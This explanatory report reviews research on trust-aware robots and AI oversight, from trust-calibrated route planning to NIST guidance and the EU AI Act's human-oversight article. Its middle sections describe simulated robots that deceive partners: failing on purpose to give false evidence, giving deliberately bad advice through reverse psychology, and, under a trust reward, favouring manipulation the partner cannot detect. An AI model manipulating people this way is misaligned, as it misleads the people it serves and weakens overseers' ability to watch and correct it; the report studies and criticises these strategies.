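Zahedi and colleagues estimated from their experiment that people watch 72%, 64%, 52% and 23% of the time at four levels of trust, from lowest to highest. They set *P* to 0 for the efficient route, so taking it at the second level lowers trust 64% of the time and raises it 36% of the time. At the top level, it lowers trust only 23% of the time. For most of the settings they tried, the best policy was to act as expected at the two lower levels and efficiently at the two higher ones.

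In a test of this policy, 79 people, nearly all students, each supervised a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, participants could watch the robot or earn extra points by labelling images. They rated their trust after every round, and this rating determined the robot's next task. The study measured total cost by combining the cost of the robot's routes with the minutes people spent watching. This total averaged 156 for the trust-aware robot and 3,170 for a robot that always acted as expected. On a scale from 0 to 1, final trust averaged 0.74 for the trust-aware robot, 0.55 for a robot that chose between the routes at random and 0.39 for one that always took the efficient route.

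The difference in cost is so large mainly because of one task. In that task, at the highest level of trust, the expected route cost 500 and the efficient one 19. In the other three tasks, the expected route cost between 8 and 17. If it had cost 40 instead of 500, a robot that always acted as expected would have cost at most 430 over ten rounds, even with constant watching. The experiment shows that building trust can save money, but the size of the saving depends on the costs the researchers chose.

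Zahedi and colleagues also excluded everyone who had watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, because those people had seen too little of its behaviour. They don't report how many people were left, but their test statistics imply 52 of the 79. This could bias the comparison, because how often people watch depends partly on how much they trust the robot. It also removes many who could have shown whether trust grows when nobody watches.

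### What if the robot is wrong?

In this model, the robot's map is always correct, so the supervisor has nothing to gain from watching and complete trust is appropriate. A real robot's map may be out of date, and a supervisor who sees the robot take a strange route can't tell whether the route is a shortcut or a mistake.

Suppose the robot fails in 20 of 1,000 tasks. At the monitoring rates that Zahedi and colleagues estimated, about 6 of these failures would go unobserved at the lowest level of trust and about 15 at the highest. Higher trust makes the robot more efficient but removes much of the protection that monitoring provides against its mistakes.

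The experiment's scoring made watching the robot unattractive. A participant who labelled images instead got 200 points if the robot succeeded and lost 100 if it failed. A participant who watched got 100 points if the robot succeeded and 50 for stopping a faulty plan. With these scores, watching gives a higher average score only if the robot fails more than 40% of the time, even if the participant notices every failure. If the penalty for an unobserved failure were 5,000 points, watching would give a higher average score above a failure rate of about 2%.

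The early rounds also show the supervisor only that the robot can follow a route the supervisor already believed would work. The efficient routes used later depend on the robot's map being correct where it differs from the supervisor's, and the early rounds don't test that. An occasional unexpected route with an explanation would be a better test.

Zahedi and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that a robot unsure of its map should include in its planning a small chance of failing while nobody is watching, which would bring a large penalty and a sharp loss of trust. This could stop it from seeking complete trust. They did not test the idea, and it would work only if the robot had a realistic estimate of how often its map is wrong.

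### When a planner lowers trust on purpose

A robot that plans around trust may also benefit from reducing it. Chen and colleagues calculated what their robot should do if it would drop the wine glass 90% of the time. Letting it try would score −7.8 on average, compared with 0 if the person stepped in. They also gave the robot the option of failing deliberately and a smaller reward, 0.3, for moving a bottle.

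The best plan was then to reach for the can first, to find out how much the person trusted the robot. If the person let it continue, the robot would deliberately fail with the bottles so that the person would step in before it reached for the glass. Failing with all three bottles loses only 0.9 points, which is worthwhile if it makes the person about 12 percentage points more likely to save the glass.

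In 10,000 simulated runs, this plan scored −1.36 on average, while a plan that maximised trust scored −1.65. Chen and colleagues conclude that a robot shouldn't always try to maximise trust. They are right, because a robot that usually drops glasses shouldn't be trusted with them. But this robot lowers trust by giving people false evidence that it handles bottles badly. Chen and colleagues note that their robot arm can't speak, but a sign saying that it can't lift glass would be more honest and wouldn't discourage people from letting it move bottles.

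Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, found a more deceptive strategy in simulations of a person and a robot searching 15 sites for threats. At each site, the robot advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear. In one version of the model, people who distrust the advice use their own judgement, and in another they do the opposite of what the robot recommends.

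If the robot assumes that people who don't trust its advice do the opposite, low trust is as useful to it as high trust. Someone whose trust is 0.2 does the opposite 80% of the time, so the robot can get her to wear the gear by advising against it. That advice turns out to be bad, which lowers her trust further and makes her easier to steer. When the robot assumed that people would use their own judgement, it did not manipulate them.

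Guo and colleagues tried to stop the manipulation by giving the robot a bonus whenever its recommendation matched the actual danger. The bonus fell from about 30 points at the first site to almost nothing by the last. The table shows the results for an accurate robot when trust began at 0.33. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Robot's assumption and reward | Score if people do the opposite | Score if people use their own judgement | Final trust |
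|---|---|---|---|
| People do the opposite, no bonus | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
| People do the opposite, bonus | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
| People use their own judgement, no bonus | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |

The bonus stopped trust from falling, but it lowered the team's score when people did the opposite of what the robot recommended. When people used their own judgement instead, the bonus raised the score, because the robot's attempts to manipulate them had been lowering it. If trust started high, the bonus barely lowered the score. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that people use reverse psychology on each other, but they did not test whether people do the opposite of what a robot recommends. A developer who assumes this without testing it could build a robot that manipulates people and also performs worse.

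The bonus also shrinks when only a few sites remain, so the robot still manipulates people at the last one. This is a weakness of the weighted sum, which treats honesty as one goal among others. A minimum standard requiring the robot to always recommend what it believes is best would apply at every site.

Rewarding trust can even teach a robot to hide its deception. *ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) simulates a card game in which players can lie about the cards they put down. A robot secretly knows whether the opponent is lying and advises its partner whether to challenge. Yu and colleagues trained one robot only to help the team win and another with an added reward for trust. According to their formula, this reward applied only when trust was low. The table shows how often each robot successfully used reverse psychology on a distrustful partner.

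| Robot | Opponent lying | Opponent honest | Correct decisions when trust was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for winning | 3,484 | 454 | 73% |
| Also rewarded for trust | 192 | 1,468 | 42% |

When the opponent is lying, successful reverse psychology leads the partner to challenge, and the cards are turned over, revealing that the robot gave bad advice. When the opponent is honest, it leads the partner not to challenge, so the cards stay face down and the partner can't detect the manipulation. The added reward cut total manipulation by more than half but more than tripled the undetectable kind. Yu and colleagues describe this as a good balance between trust and performance. But the trust it protects depends on the partner not finding out about the manipulation, and at low trust the team made fewer correct decisions than with random advice (53%).

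The reward that Guo and colleagues proposed is safer because the robot earns it for giving correct advice, whereas the reward in the card game depends on trust itself, no matter how the robot gains it. A company that rewards an assistant for high trust ratings could create the same problem. Both studies used only simulated people, so neither shows how often real users would notice the manipulation or how they would react.

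### A checklist for human designers

Human designers can also create trust that a system hasn't earned, often without meaning to. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, offer a method called MATCH for avoiding this. It deals with *trustworthiness cues*, which are anything in a product that affects how much people trust the AI, from an accuracy figure to a polished design. The method has four steps:

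1. List the qualities that should determine trust, such as the system's accuracy, its purpose and how it reaches its answers.
2. List the cues that tell users about these qualities, along with any other cues that may affect trust.
3. Check whether each cue is truthful, relevant to those qualities, and likely to give each group of users the right amount of trust.
4. Among the cues that pass, favour the ones that are expensive to produce, within the company's budget.

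A cue is more likely to produce the right amount of trust if users are able and motivated to examine it, or if it doesn't trigger a misleading rule of thumb such as "it gives explanations, so it must be good". Liao and Sundar apply this test to an imaginary app that suggests diagnoses to patients and their doctors, rating how likely each cue is to give the two groups the right amount of trust.

| Cue | Doctors | Patients |
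|---|---|---|
| The suggested diagnosis | High | Low |
| Accuracy figures | Medium | Medium |
| Explanation of the diagnosis | High | Low |
| Documentation and review board certificate | High | High |
| Doctors' ratings of the app's diagnoses | Not applicable | High |

The app's chatbot and sleek appearance fail the relevance test because they affect trust without showing how good the diagnoses are. Liao and Sundar suggest making such features less prominent for new users who rely on the app too much. That would make the app a little less attractive, trading some usability for better-founded trust.

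The ratings are Liao and Sundar's own judgements, based on earlier studies. The researchers recommend that companies test the cues with real users. The certificate's high rating is questionable because the certificate comes from the company's own review board. Liao and Sundar assume in this example that the company is honest.

Liao and Sundar's preference for expensive cues comes from *costly signalling*, a theory in biology about why some signals are hard to fake. An expensive signal is reliable if only a high-quality sender can produce it. But a rich company can pay for thorough documentation and a well-designed explanation screen even if its product is poor. Liao and Sundar acknowledge that expensive cues may put small companies at a disadvantage. The most useful cues, such as good results in an independent test, are hard to obtain with a bad product.

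### How practitioners think about appropriate trust

*Practising Appropriate Trust in Human-Centred AI Design* (Degachi, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2024) describes three workshops with 13 graduate students who were already working on AI projects. The students were asked to plan an AI system to help patients and family doctors manage diabetes. They approached appropriate trust in three ways: developing the system ethically, for example by protecting privacy; telling users what it could and couldn't do; and giving users control over it.

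One group discussed how the system could protect patients without constantly exposing their data. If a patient missed an insulin dose, the system would remind the patient first and alert the doctor only if the patient still didn't record the dose. The doctor might see only the alert, not the underlying data. This approach settles the conflict with a minimum standard, since privacy comes first until the risk to the patient passes a certain point. Other participants wanted patients to choose whether to share details of their diet, or to use a slider to set how much information they saw.

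Although the workshops were about appropriate trust, participants often gave reasons for increasing trust. One wanted to be able to correct the system "so I have more trust it will do right the next time". Whether that trust would be appropriate depends on whether the corrections improve the system. A company could easily make the same mistake and count every rise in trust as a success. The study is too small to show how common this is, and all the participants were students. It also provides more evidence about what they wanted than about what they would give up to get it.

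### What official guidance requires

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists qualities of a trustworthy system in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in 2023. They include reliability, safety, privacy and explainability, and NIST warns that they can conflict. For example, methods that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are scarce. NIST doesn't give weights for these qualities, but leaves organisations to decide how to balance them in their own setting, openly and in a way they can justify.

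The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as many used in hiring and credit decisions. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, monitor it, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of *automation bias*, the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves providers considerable freedom.

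The article does not apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). They were delayed partly because the technical standards aren't ready. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

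Awareness of automation bias may do little to reduce it. Developers who knew of security problems with coding agents were more likely than others to approve actions without checking them closely. A provider might try to satisfy the article with a training video and an on-screen warning, even if reviewers still accepted most of the system's mistakes.

A measurable minimum standard would be more demanding. Before using a system, an organisation could add known errors to its output and require reviewers to catch a certain share of them without rejecting too many correct answers. In the invented example, a requirement to catch 40% of errors would rule out design A, however many warnings it displayed. The organisation would also have to repeat the test during ordinary work, because reviewers who expect errors may be more careful than those who have seen hundreds of correct answers in a row.
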